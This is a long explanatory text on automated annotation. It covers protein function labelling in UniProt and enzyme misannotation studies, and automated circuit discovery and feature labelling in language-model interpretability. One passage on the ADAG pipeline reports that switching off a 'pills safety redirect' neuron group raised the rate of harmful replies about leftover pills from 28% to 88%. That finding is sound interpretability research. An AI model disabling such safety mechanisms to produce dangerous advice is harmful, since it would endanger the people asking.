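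Applying the rules is also fast. MacDougall and colleagues applied every rule to roughly 180 million proteins in about an hour and a half on 100 processor cores, or about 3 milliseconds of one core's time per protein. That figure excludes the search for family matches, which takes much longer. On an ordinary four-core desktop processor, annotating a bacterium's 4,500 proteins took six hours, and the search took all but a few minutes of that time.

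At the fly jamboree, each scientist reviewed about 250 genes in two weeks. At that rate, one person would need 36 weeks to review 4,500 genes. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the fly scientists also had to determine where each gene began and ended.

For a new bacterial genome, the extra work of assigning functions is mostly a few hours of computing. Producing the knowledge that the programs copy is more expensive. Salaries for curators and software developers make up 70% of UniProt's costs, according to *The ultimate colleague on your biological research team* (2025), a post on the database's blog.

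Running the same programs on every genome also makes species easier to compare. Researchers who submit genomes to GenBank use many different pipelines, and Goudey and colleagues note that different methods can annotate the same genome very differently. If two teams annotate two species, a gene may seem to be missing from one only because the methods differ. RefSeq's re-annotation reduces this problem for the genomes it covers. UniRule's coverage is also fairly even, at 30% of entries for both bacteria and eukaryotes and 21% for archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. But a mistake in a rule affects every species the rule covers.

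Perhaps the greatest gain from automation is that all the annotations can be redone. At each release UniProt checks every unreviewed entry against every rule, so correcting a rule updates all the proteins that depend on it. UniProt also looks for rules whose family models have changed or whose reviewed proteins no longer agree. Curators then revise the rule or the reviewed entries, or withdraw the rule if neither works. In early 2020 UniRule supplied 722 million separate annotations, and UniProt could recompute them all in an afternoon once it had the family matches.

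Computers also help keep reviewed entries up to date. In its November 2026 release, UniProt revised the annotations of 506,048 reviewed entries, 88% of the total. A few dozen curators can't reread half a million entries between releases, so most of these changes must have been bulk edits.

### Which proteomes UniProt keeps

UniProt does not keep every protein sequence, even though automated annotation takes little work. Researchers sequence some species repeatedly, and each new genome adds a proteome, the full set of proteins that it encodes. Most of these proteins are nearly identical to ones already in the database. Bateman and colleagues explain that such near-duplicates add little information, slow searches and make the results less useful.

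UniProt therefore decided to restrict its central database mainly to reference proteomes, which it selects to represent each species. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) describes how a new program chooses them. The program first groups similar proteins from different proteomes of the same species, and favours proteomes whose proteins fall into many of the groups. It then clusters proteomes that share at least half of their protein groups, so a genetically diverse species can have more than one reference. Curators can also choose proteomes, such as those of well-studied laboratory species.

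UniProt expected the change to let it cover 34% more species with 43% fewer proteins. Regardless of proteome, it keeps all reviewed entries and any unreviewed ones that have experimental Gene Ontology annotations or other important data, such as a known three-dimensional structure.

The removals began in October 2025, and UniProt originally planned to finish them in the January 2026 release. That release still contained 203 million entries. ELIXIR's *Redefining UniProt reference proteomes and upcoming changes in UniProtKB*, a notice for a training webinar, says the removals will finish after the first half of 2026.

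The removed proteins remain available in UniParc, UniProt's archive of more than a billion sequences, but without the full functional annotation of the central database. The share of UniProt entries with a known function could rise simply because UniProt has deleted poorly annotated entries.

### Why a real similarity can give the wrong label

Levy and colleagues distinguish two reasons why label transfer goes wrong. The matching protein's annotation may be false, in which case the program copies an existing error. Or the annotation may be correct but the new protein does something else, an error that would occur even with a perfect database.

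A program can mislabel a protein when its match to a known protein covers only part of the sequence. Many proteins consist of several domains, segments that fold independently and that evolution has combined in different ways. The enzyme IMP dehydrogenase, which helps make building blocks for DNA, usually contains two small regulatory segments called CBS domains as well as the part that carries out its reaction. CBS domains also appear in many proteins that aren't IMP dehydrogenases, and a program that uses only the strength of the match could label any of them as one. Requiring the match to cover most of both proteins prevents many such errors, but it also rejects some correct matches.

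Sometimes the matching part of two proteins isn't evidence of a shared function or even a shared ancestor. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* (Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber, 2010) describes a search for the function of Alt a 1, a fungal protein. The search found a statistically significant match with a family of bacterial proteins that bind dissolved substances outside the cell, but they shared only a signal peptide, a short segment that directs a cell to export a protein. Signal peptides resemble one another because they all need a water-repelling stretch to work, whether or not they share an ancestor.

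A similar search for the yeast protein Eco1 found an apparently significant match with a family of acetyltransferases, enzymes that attach acetyl groups to other molecules. Experiments later confirmed that Eco1 is an acetyltransferase. The researchers could not have known from the match score alone which result to trust. Wong and colleagues found signal peptides or similar segments that cross cell membranes in 1,214 of the 10,340 family models in a 2008 release of Pfam. They recommended flagging matches with these models so that users would check them.

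A match along the whole length of a protein can mislead too. Biologists group distantly related families into superfamilies, whose members often share a fold, the overall three-dimensional shape of the protein. In the enolase superfamily, for example, enolase removes water from a molecule during the breakdown of sugar. Mandelate racemase converts a different molecule into its mirror image, and muconate lactonizing enzyme forms a ring in a third. All three begin by pulling a hydrogen ion off their target at a similar position, but their overall reactions differ. The shared fold justifies a label such as "member of the enolase superfamily". Naming a specific reaction on that evidence alone would be overprediction, which means giving a label more specific than the evidence supports.

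Gene duplication can cause errors between much closer relatives, because one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. *Convergent evolution of Trichomonas vaginalis lactate dehydrogenase from malate dehydrogenase* (Wu, Fiser and colleagues, 1999) describes a case in a single-celled human parasite that has both enzymes. Malate dehydrogenase (EC 1.1.1.37) carries out much the same chemistry as lactate dehydrogenase, but on malate, a slightly larger molecule with an extra acidic group.

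The parasite's lactate dehydrogenase resembles its own malate dehydrogenase more than it resembles any other lactate dehydrogenase. The likely explanation is that a malate dehydrogenase gene duplicated fairly recently and one copy switched to lactate. Suppose that a pipeline came across this enzyme before anyone had tested it:

- The best match would be the parasite's malate dehydrogenase, so the pipeline would assign 1.1.1.37, which is wrong.
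- A family model would probably give the same answer, because the enzyme has most of the features of a malate dehydrogenase.
- A rule that checked position 91 could avoid the error. Malate dehydrogenase has the amino acid arginine there, which holds on to malate's extra acidic group. The lactate enzyme has leucine instead.

Wu and colleagues confirmed the importance of that position by replacing the leucine with arginine, which turned the lactate dehydrogenase into a malate dehydrogenase. But when they put leucine into the parasite's real malate dehydrogenase, the altered enzyme had no measurable activity on lactate. A rule about position 91 could therefore show that "malate dehydrogenase" was the wrong label, but confirming "lactate dehydrogenase" requires testing the enzyme or a very close relative.

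### The partial-number error

A careful annotator who didn't know which of the two molecules the parasite's enzyme worked on could write EC 1.1.1.-, with a dash in place of the last part. That would be correct, since both enzymes belong to 1.1.1. On a protein, 1.1.1.- can mean that the enzyme catalyzes some reaction of this type, but we don't know which. However, biochemists also give partial numbers like this to known reactions that don't yet have a full number of their own.

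Green and Karp (2005), in *Genome annotation errors in pathway databases due to semantic ambiguity in partial EC numbers*, showed that software can assign genes to the wrong reactions when it matches them by partial EC numbers. KEGG, a widely used database of metabolic pathways, linked genes to reactions by matching their EC numbers. Seventeen reactions in KEGG had the partial number 1.1.1.-, as did three genes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and KEGG assigned all three genes to 15 of those reactions. Experiments had already shown that two of the genes had only one function each, and that those functions were different.

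Green and Karp found this error in 6.8% of KEGG's gene–reaction assignments for *E. coli*, and in two other databases. No similarity search had failed, and the original annotations could all have been correct. The error arose in the matching step, which took genes whose exact reaction was unknown and assigned them to specific reactions that shared their partial EC number. Software can avoid this by not matching partial numbers, or by giving each reaction its own identifier, as the Rhea catalogue does, so that a reaction without a full EC number still has an unambiguous name.

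## Automated circuit analysis and what it has gained

Software for circuit analysis has to find the components that matter for an output, label each one, and group them into a description of the circuit that a person can read. Researchers automated the first step several years ago. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) observes that working out what these components do still takes mostly human effort. Much of the recent research tries to automate that too.

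### Finding the components

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by patching heads, using each result to choose the next experiment. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated much of this with a program called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. The program tries removing edges one at a time and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, keeps only those whose removal makes the model clearly worse at the task. A person still has to choose the task, and the program doesn't explain what the remaining parts do.

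Each test takes a separate run of the model, which is slow when there are thousands of edges. Attribution patching estimates the results instead. Suppose a component has the value *h* on the original prompt and *h*′ on a prompt with different names. The estimated effect of replacing one value with the other is

*E* ≈ (*h* − *h*′) × ∂*L*/∂*h*

where *L* is the model's preference for the right answer and ∂*L*/∂*h* is the gradient, the rate at which *L* changes when *h* changes slightly. If *h* is 3, *h*′ is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the replacement should cost the right answer 1 point. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients of all the components at once. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant between *h* and *h*′, so it can be badly wrong if the component feeds a unit with a threshold. Even so, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026)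 reports that attribution patching has outperformed ACDC in tests.

Testing components one at a time, by either method, can miss parts that stand in for each other, such as the backup name movers. A complete test would switch off every combination of components, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing every combination by learning a ranking of all the components together. At each training step, the method draws a random number *k*, leaves roughly the *k* highest-scoring components unchanged, and replaces the values of the others with values from a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores to help the model keep its original answer. Because *k* keeps changing, the same ranking can be used for circuits of every size.

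In September 2026 this method led a public benchmark for finding circuits, with 5.6 points against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does would score about 1. This method's circuits favour it much more strongly, probably because they leave out components that work against it, such as the negative name movers. The ranking is good at finding what drives an answer, but a circuit with such a score isn't a faithful copy of the model. The researchers recognise that the score has no upper limit, and they add a second measure that counts only how often the circuit favours the right answer, on which their method also did well.

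Researchers can now choose from many such methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) packages thirteen of them, though its developers have tried seven of those only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for attribution graphs that runs on popular open models, and Neuronpedia hosts the interface.

### Labelling a component

Most software that writes labels follows a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. According to *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the researchers ran a large collection of text through a model and saved the passages that activated each neuron most. They gave each neuron's passages, with the activation at every token, to a larger language model called the explainer, which wrote a description of the neuron.

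A second language model, the simulator, then tests the description. It sees the description and some text but not the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

*r* = ∑(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / √(∑(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × ∑(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²)

*ā* and *p̄* are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

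Suppose a feature activates at 9 on "Dallas" and 3 on "Austin" in the sentence "Dallas lies north of Austin", and at 0 on the other words. With the label "cities in Texas", a simulator might predict 10 for both cities and 0 elsewhere, which gives a score of 0.84. With the label "Dallas", it might predict 10 for Dallas alone, which gives 0.94. The narrower label scores higher on this sentence but could easily score lower on a passage about Houston, so the score depends on which text the researchers use.

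Researchers soon applied the method to features from sparse autoencoders as well as to neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scaled it up in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). A person labeling one feature a minute would need about eight years of full-time work to label a million.

Activations show where a feature was active but not what made it active, so explainers sometimes write uninformative labels such as "variety of words on variety of topics", an example from Golimblevskaia and colleagues. One of their two remedies, WeightLens, labels features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, and it does so without an explainer. It searches the model's weights for tokens with unusually strong connections to the feature, runs each candidate through the model, and keeps those that activate the feature.

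CircuitLens is a method for explaining features that depend on context. It calculates which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through the attention heads, and hides the rest of the passage from the explainer. It also groups the passages by the components that caused the activation. The explainer describes each group separately and then combines the descriptions, so a feature with two meanings is more likely to get a label that covers both. Golimblevskaia and colleagues worked with three small models, GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Other researchers train models to translate activations directly into text.

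### Grouping neurons by what drives them

A graph with hundreds of labelled nodes is still hard to read. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that groups the nodes into supernodes and labels each group. The pipeline normally uses the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, and keeps each neuron that accounts for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

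For every neuron it keeps, ADAG calculates two lists of numbers. The first is the input attribution, which divides the neuron's activation among the tokens of the prompt. The second is the output contribution, which gives the neuron's effect on each candidate answer:

*I*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*m*/∂*x*ᵢ

*C*ⱼ = *m* × ∂*y*ⱼ/∂*m*

Here *m* is the neuron's activation, *x*ᵢ is the set of numbers that represents token *i*, and *y*ⱼ is the score the model gives to candidate *j*. The first formula multiplies each number in *x*ᵢ by its gradient and adds up the results. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit of activation raises the score of "Austin" by 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6 to that score.

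The usual evidence for a label covers only the token where the neuron is active and the word it promotes next. Arora and colleagues tested whether that is enough on 128 neurons sampled from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the neurons depended increasingly on text further back, which the two lists take into account.

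The pipeline then compares every pair of neurons. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. If *a* is the similarity of the two input lists and *b* that of the two output lists, with negative values set to zero, the overall similarity is their harmonic mean:

*s* = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

ADAG averages *s* over all the prompts whose graphs include both neurons. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons that respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but promote mostly different answers (*b* = 0.1) would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18. If one neuron promotes exactly the answers that the other suppresses, *b* and *s* are both zero. This matters because if a group contained both neurons, their effects would partly cancel when a researcher switched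 it off.

The next step, spectral clustering, treats the similarities as a network in which similar neurons have strong links. From the table of similarities *S* it computes

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *S* *D*^(−1/2)

where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues give every neuron a position in space, and strongly linked neurons end up close together. A standard algorithm called *k*-means then divides the positions into *k* groups. The researchers chose *k* by hand, with 64 groups for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition problems, so the pipeline isn't quite free of human judgement.

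When ADAG sorted neurons into 64 groups on the capitals questions, almost no pair within a group had opposite effects on every answer. When *k*-means was applied directly to the lists, 10.3% of pairs did. However, ADAG's groups weren't sharply separate. Their silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that neurons are much closer to their own group than to any other.

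Finally, ADAG uses explainers and simulators to label each group's inputs and outputs. Arora and colleagues evaluated the labels using eight groups that people had already picked out in the Dallas circuit. An expert and a language model each wrote a description of every group from the same examples, and a simulator scored both descriptions.

| Group | Input label, expert | Input label, model | Output label, expert | Output label, model |
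|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The expert and the model each won four groups on inputs, while the model won seven and tied one on outputs. But the model's score is the best of 20 attempts, which the same kind of simulator selected, and increasing the attempts from 5 to 20 substantially improved the input scores. The expert apparently had only one attempt at each group. The results cover only eight groups, one circuit and one expert, so they suggest that the model's labels are comparable to a person's but don't establish that the model's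 are better.

Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced that to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Switching off most of the other groups individually had little effect.

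The labels were sometimes inconsistent or unclear. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's tables and "state tokens" in another. Some of the underlying input descriptions are garbled, including one that begins with "mustacheardownloader".

The pipeline was more informative on a case where the answer wasn't already obvious. An earlier study had found a prompt that sometimes got Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. ADAG used about 150 variants of the prompt to sort the neurons into 20 groups. The rate of harmful replies rose from 28% to 88% when the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect", and to 90% when they instead doubled the activity of a group that responded to the word "ridiculous". Both interventions also made more replies incoherent (21% and 13%, up from 5%), but that can't account for such large increases.

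### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would work. Their pipeline uses one language model, GPT-5 mini, for every step. The model first describes each feature from five passages of text and a list of the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and assigns features to them. It may leave a feature ungrouped.
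2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds them to existing groups. It creates a new group only when it finds a relevant concept that none of the existing groups covers.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions contain many rules like those curators write for themselves. Group names can have at most five words. Features that represent Texas must stay separate from features that make the model say "Texas". The rules also forbid most groups about grammar or punctuation, which keeps the graph readable but could hide the mechanism if the model's answer depends on grammar.

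Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare the results with the 15 hand-annotated graphs. In the feature test, a language model receives a group's label and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In the text test, it receives ten passages and must pick the five that activate features in the group.

| Who grouped the features | Features grouped per graph | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
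|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Model, given the top 50 features | 27 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Model, given the top 100 features | 49 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Model, given every feature | 208 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours the pipeline because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading the same descriptions that the test uses, while people had worked from the graphs and the raw text. The text test is fairer because its passages come straight from the data, and on this test the automatic and human groups are about equal. Repeating the tests with two other models as judges gave much the same pattern. So the automatic groups seem to be as coherent as the human ones, and can cover about six times as many features.

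The 100 capitals prompts were a different kind of test because the researchers knew which intermediate step to expect. Half the prompts involved a US state and half a country. In two of the three failures, the graph contained the right features but the pipeline didn't group them. In the third, the features were missing from the pruned graph. When Patel and colleagues switched off the groups they had found, the correct answer became less likely. Doubling the groups' activity made it more likely.

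The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had shown that a language model can add numbers along two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems to see if it would find anything similar. Most of the groups had labels that named something in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, or vague labels such as "year digits". Only 12 of 1,885 groups had labels that described an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A good score shows that a group is coherent, but its label may still explain nothing about how the model reached its answer.

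ADAG did better on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. For 18 + 24, it found groups of neurons with labels such as "sums near 42", and another group that was active when the sum was even. This may be because ADAG groups neurons by their causes and effects across thousands of sums, while a description written from general text is unlikely to mention sums near 42. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison isn't controlled. Switching off or doubling any single ADAG group didn't change the model's answer to 18 + 24.

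### Testing features on related prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short prompts, called probes, about the concepts in the original prompt. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline measures each feature's activity on every probe and records where it peaks.

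The pipeline named one feature "Say (capital)" because it was helping the model output the word "capital". On the probes, the feature peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital". In the original prompt it had peaked on "is", so from that prompt alone it looked like a detector for the word "is".

The rules apply in a fixed order. If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other word, it represents that word. If it peaks mainly on function words, such as "is" and "the", and is in layer 7 or later, it promotes the word next to them. A feature that is active throughout the probes represents a relationship. Most of the remaining features respond to a family of related words. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. As with UniRule in UniProt, a researcher who doubts a name can look up the rule that produced it. However,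 Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on trial circuits and did not test how much the results depend on those thresholds.

For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the rules placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups. A human-annotated version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups carried 53% of the total influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 30% for the human-annotated groups.

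Birardi and Paulo tested the groups with the kind of swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". They took prompts about each of the other 49 states, suppressed the features for that state and amplified the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. If the groups are right, the model should answer "Austin". The swap succeeded for 40 of the 49 states with automatic groups and for 38 with human groups for the Dallas side, a difference too small to show that either method is better. It never succeeded with random features from the same layers, and it succeeded for at most 6 states with the most influential features chosen regardless of label.

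They then extended the test to every pair of states and to three other kinds of question, for a total of 44,596 interventions. Swaps succeeded for 72.8% of state pairs and 77.8% of pairs of book characters, where the model has to name the author. The success rate was only 41.7% for products and their founders, and 18.9% for paintings and the first names of their painters. With random features, it never exceeded 8%.

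These success rates are higher than someone would get by using the labels to plan a single intervention. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for a strength of amplification that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. They ran a similar search with the random features, so the labels clearly do carry information.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) simplifies many circuits for similar tasks and then groups the features that often end up in the same supernode. One group contained features that recognise repeated text, which researchers already knew some attention heads do. If such groups are also valid for other tasks, researchers could reuse their labels instead of working them out again for every graph.

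### Cost, speed and coverage

The clearest gain is in cost. Patel and colleagues spent about $0.05 to annotate a graph with 40 to 80 features, and about $0.60 for one with around 585. A researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully, so even the larger graph, which is the better comparison, costs far less to annotate automatically.

Finding the components is fast too. Arora and colleagues computed graphs for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors, or roughly two seconds per problem. Probe prompting takes longer, at 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single processor, but requires almost no human time.

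At these prices, researchers can annotate graphs without knowing whether they will be interesting. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4 then rated every graph on five criteria, such as whether it contained a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers read the ten highest-rated graphs and found two interesting.

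One of the two graphs was for Gemma-2-2B completing the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". The model predicted "Fork", and the graph contained several groups of features about rivers, although the sentence doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have represented the river before naming it. The other graph, for a sentence about an Academy Award, had separate groups of features for several award categories that the model was treating as candidates at once.

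The 1,000 graphs yielded only two finds, but people had to read just ten graphs to get them. Nobody read the other 990, so it is unknown how many interesting graphs GPT-5.4 rejected.

Automation also allows comparisons that few people would have the patience to make by hand. Patel and colleagues repeated all 100 capitals prompts with MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. Their pipeline could group 60.2% of the features but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a prompt about Burlington, only the transcoder version had a group for Vermont. This suggests that descriptions of single neurons are often too unclear to group. ADAG partly avoids this problem by comparing causes and effects before writing labels.

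The most thorough coverage so far comes from work on Geneformer, a model of cells built much like a language model. Its tokens are genes, and each of its "texts" is the gene activity of one cell. Researchers had already labelled many of its features by matching them to the Gene Ontology, Reactome and KEGG. An earlier study traced the effects of only 30 features per layer, all chosen from the best annotated.

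Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, traced all 4,065 features in one layer that were active often enough to measure. He switched off each feature in turn and recorded which features in three later layers changed substantially and consistently. The experiment took 17.7 hours and found 1,393,850 connections, 27 times as many as the 52,116 from the earlier sample of 30. Features had 343 connections on average, but 72 had more than 1,000.

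Eight of the 20 best-connected features had no biological annotation, so a study that chose only annotated features would have missed them. Kendiukhov calls this annotation bias, and it resembles the bias towards well-studied genes in biology. About 46% of all the features lacked an annotation, so the top 20 were, if anything, slightly better annotated than average, and the finding doesn't mean that unannotated features are unusually important.

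The figure of 27 times should also be interpreted cautiously, because the two studies were designed differently. The earlier study followed effects into twelve later layers instead of three, which would have given it more connections per feature. It also used 200 cells per feature, while Kendiukhov used 20, so there is less evidence for each new connection. Still, the experiment shows that tracing a whole layer is practical, at least in a model of this size.

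### How large the models are

| Method | Largest model tested | What the researchers asked it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | Llama 3.1 8B | Short benchmark tasks |
| WeightLens and CircuitLens | Gemma-2-2B | No set task (single features) |
| ADAG | Qwen3 32B | State capitals |
| Three-phase grouping | Gemma-2-2B | Short factual prompts, addition, Wikipedia sentences |
| Probe prompting | Gemma-2-2B | Two-step factual questions |

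The number before the B in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and the best commercial models are far more capable. Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial model, but they grouped the features by hand.

Model size alone may not be the main obstacle. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found a cleaner circuit in Qwen3 32B than in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Building graphs from transcoder features requires first training transcoders for the model, which outside researchers can't do if its weights are secret. ADAG avoids this training by using neurons, but it still needs the weights.

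Long outputs are another problem. An attribution graph normally explains one token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, or about $600 of annotation at the higher of the two prices. A long prompt would also make each graph bigger, because every token adds its own active features. None of the three grouping studies used a prompt longer than a short paragraph.

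## Measuring how many labels are wrong

Software now labels proteins and features much faster than anyone can check them, so people who use the labels need to know how often they are wrong. The usual measure is an error rate,

*E* = *w* / *n*

where *n* is the number of labels that someone has checked and *w* is the number that turned out to be wrong. The result depends heavily on which labels people check and what they count as wrong.

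### Four ways a label can fail

- A false label states a function that the item doesn't have. "Malate dehydrogenase" would be false for the parasite enzyme that works on lactate.
- An overprediction goes beyond the evidence, as "mandelate racemase" does for a protein known only to belong to the enolase superfamily. It may still turn out to be true.
- Some labels are true only in certain contexts, as "previous-token head" may be for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M.
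- A missing label leaves out something that researchers already know, such as BLVRB's nitric oxide reactions before UniProt's curators added them.

Proteins left unlabeled have no effect on *E*, because there is no label to check. Suppose a genome has 1,000 proteins with known functions. One program labels 900 of them and gets 90 wrong, an error rate of 10%. Another labels only the 300 easiest and gets 6 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The second program has a lower error rate but supplies only 294 correct labels, compared with 810 from the first.

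### Enzymes in four databases

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured error rates for 37 enzyme families from six superfamilies. They chose families that biologists understood unusually well. Experiments had identified the amino acids that carry out each family's reaction, and curators had built a hidden Markov model of each family by hand. The families could therefore serve as a gold standard, a set of labels trusted enough to check others against.

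The researchers searched four databases for proteins labelled with one of the 37 functions. Swiss-Prot was the curated one. TrEMBL and NR, GenBank's large protein collection, contained mostly automatic annotations, and KEGG drew on other databases. The search produced 7,255 sequences, and each had to pass four checks:

1. It resembles the right superfamily.
2. It resembles the right family within that superfamily.
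3. It has the amino acids that the reaction needs.
4. It matches the family model at least as well as the worst-matching protein known to belong to the family.

A sequence that failed any check counted as misannotated. In Swiss-Prot the average rate was zero or very close to it for four of the six superfamilies, although a few individual families did badly. The other databases had much higher rates, which varied a lot between superfamilies. Three of the six show the range:

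| Superfamily | NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

The worst superfamily had an average error rate above 60%. Families within a superfamily differed even more. In the enolase superfamily, for example, every protein labelled as a fuconate dehydratase in NR passed, but 90% of those labelled as mandelate racemases failed. Ten of the 37 families had an error rate above 80% in at least one database.

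Schnoes and colleagues sorted the errors in NR by type and found that 85% were overpredictions. One protein labelled "galactonate dehydratase" scored 126.6 against that family's model, while the weakest true member scored 843.6. The mislabelled protein was probably a gluconate dehydratase, a related enzyme that works on a different sugar acid. The label was still correct about the general kind of enzyme.

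The verdicts on individual proteins seem reliable. Biologists later tested 27 of the proteins in the laboratory, and the four checks had classified 26 correctly. The overall rates depend more on choices about what to count. Schnoes and colleagues ignored words such as "putative" and "probable", so a cautious guess counted as a firm claim, which could only raise the rate. They also left out some misleading labels. One was "Mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", the name of a protein family model that covers many functions, which someone had apparently copied into the annotations. It reads like the name of an enzyme with two functions, but no such enzyme exists in the superfamily.

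The near-zero error rates in Swiss-Prot are far below the 28% to 30% that Jones and colleagues estimated for curated Gene Ontology annotations, but the two studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues counted as an error any term that didn't exactly match a similar protein's, while Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether an enzyme's stated reaction was right, in families with plenty of evidence.

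### Testing one enzyme class in the laboratory

Schnoes and colleagues used protein sequences to judge labels. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, made proteins and tested what they did. The pair studied one enzyme class, EC 1.1.3.15, whose members oxidise acids such as lactate and glycolate by passing electrons to oxygen. The enzyme database BRENDA, which imports its predicted annotations from UniProt, listed 1,058 distinct proteins in the class. Only 17 of these had experimental evidence.

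Rembeza and Engqvist picked 122 proteins from across the class, had their genes synthesised and inserted the genes into *E. coli* cells. The proteins had to dissolve before they could be tested, and only 65 did. The researchers mixed these with six acids and a chemical that reveals hydrogen peroxide, which the expected reaction produces.

All the known enzymes in the class share a domain. Of the 24 tested proteins with this domain, 14 were active. The other 41 tested proteins lacked it. Six of those oxidised only one acid, L-2-hydroxyglutarate, which suggests they are a different kind of enzyme. Most of the rest were inactive or gave inconsistent results. With further tests, the researchers confirmed four other functions among the mislabelled proteins.

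Proteins without the domain made up 78% of the class, so Rembeza and Engqvist inferred that at least 78% of the labels were wrong. The estimate relies on the missing domain as much as on the assays. A protein can fail an assay because it folded wrongly in the bacteria, and 10 of the 24 proteins with the right domain were also inactive. But the proteins without the domain also had little similarity to any known member of the class. This and the other functions make a high error rate very likely.

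Most of the mislabelled proteins here didn't belong to the superfamily their labels implied. Only about 3% of the sequences that Schnoes and colleagues checked had this fault, so the main kind of error can differ greatly from one group of enzymes to another.

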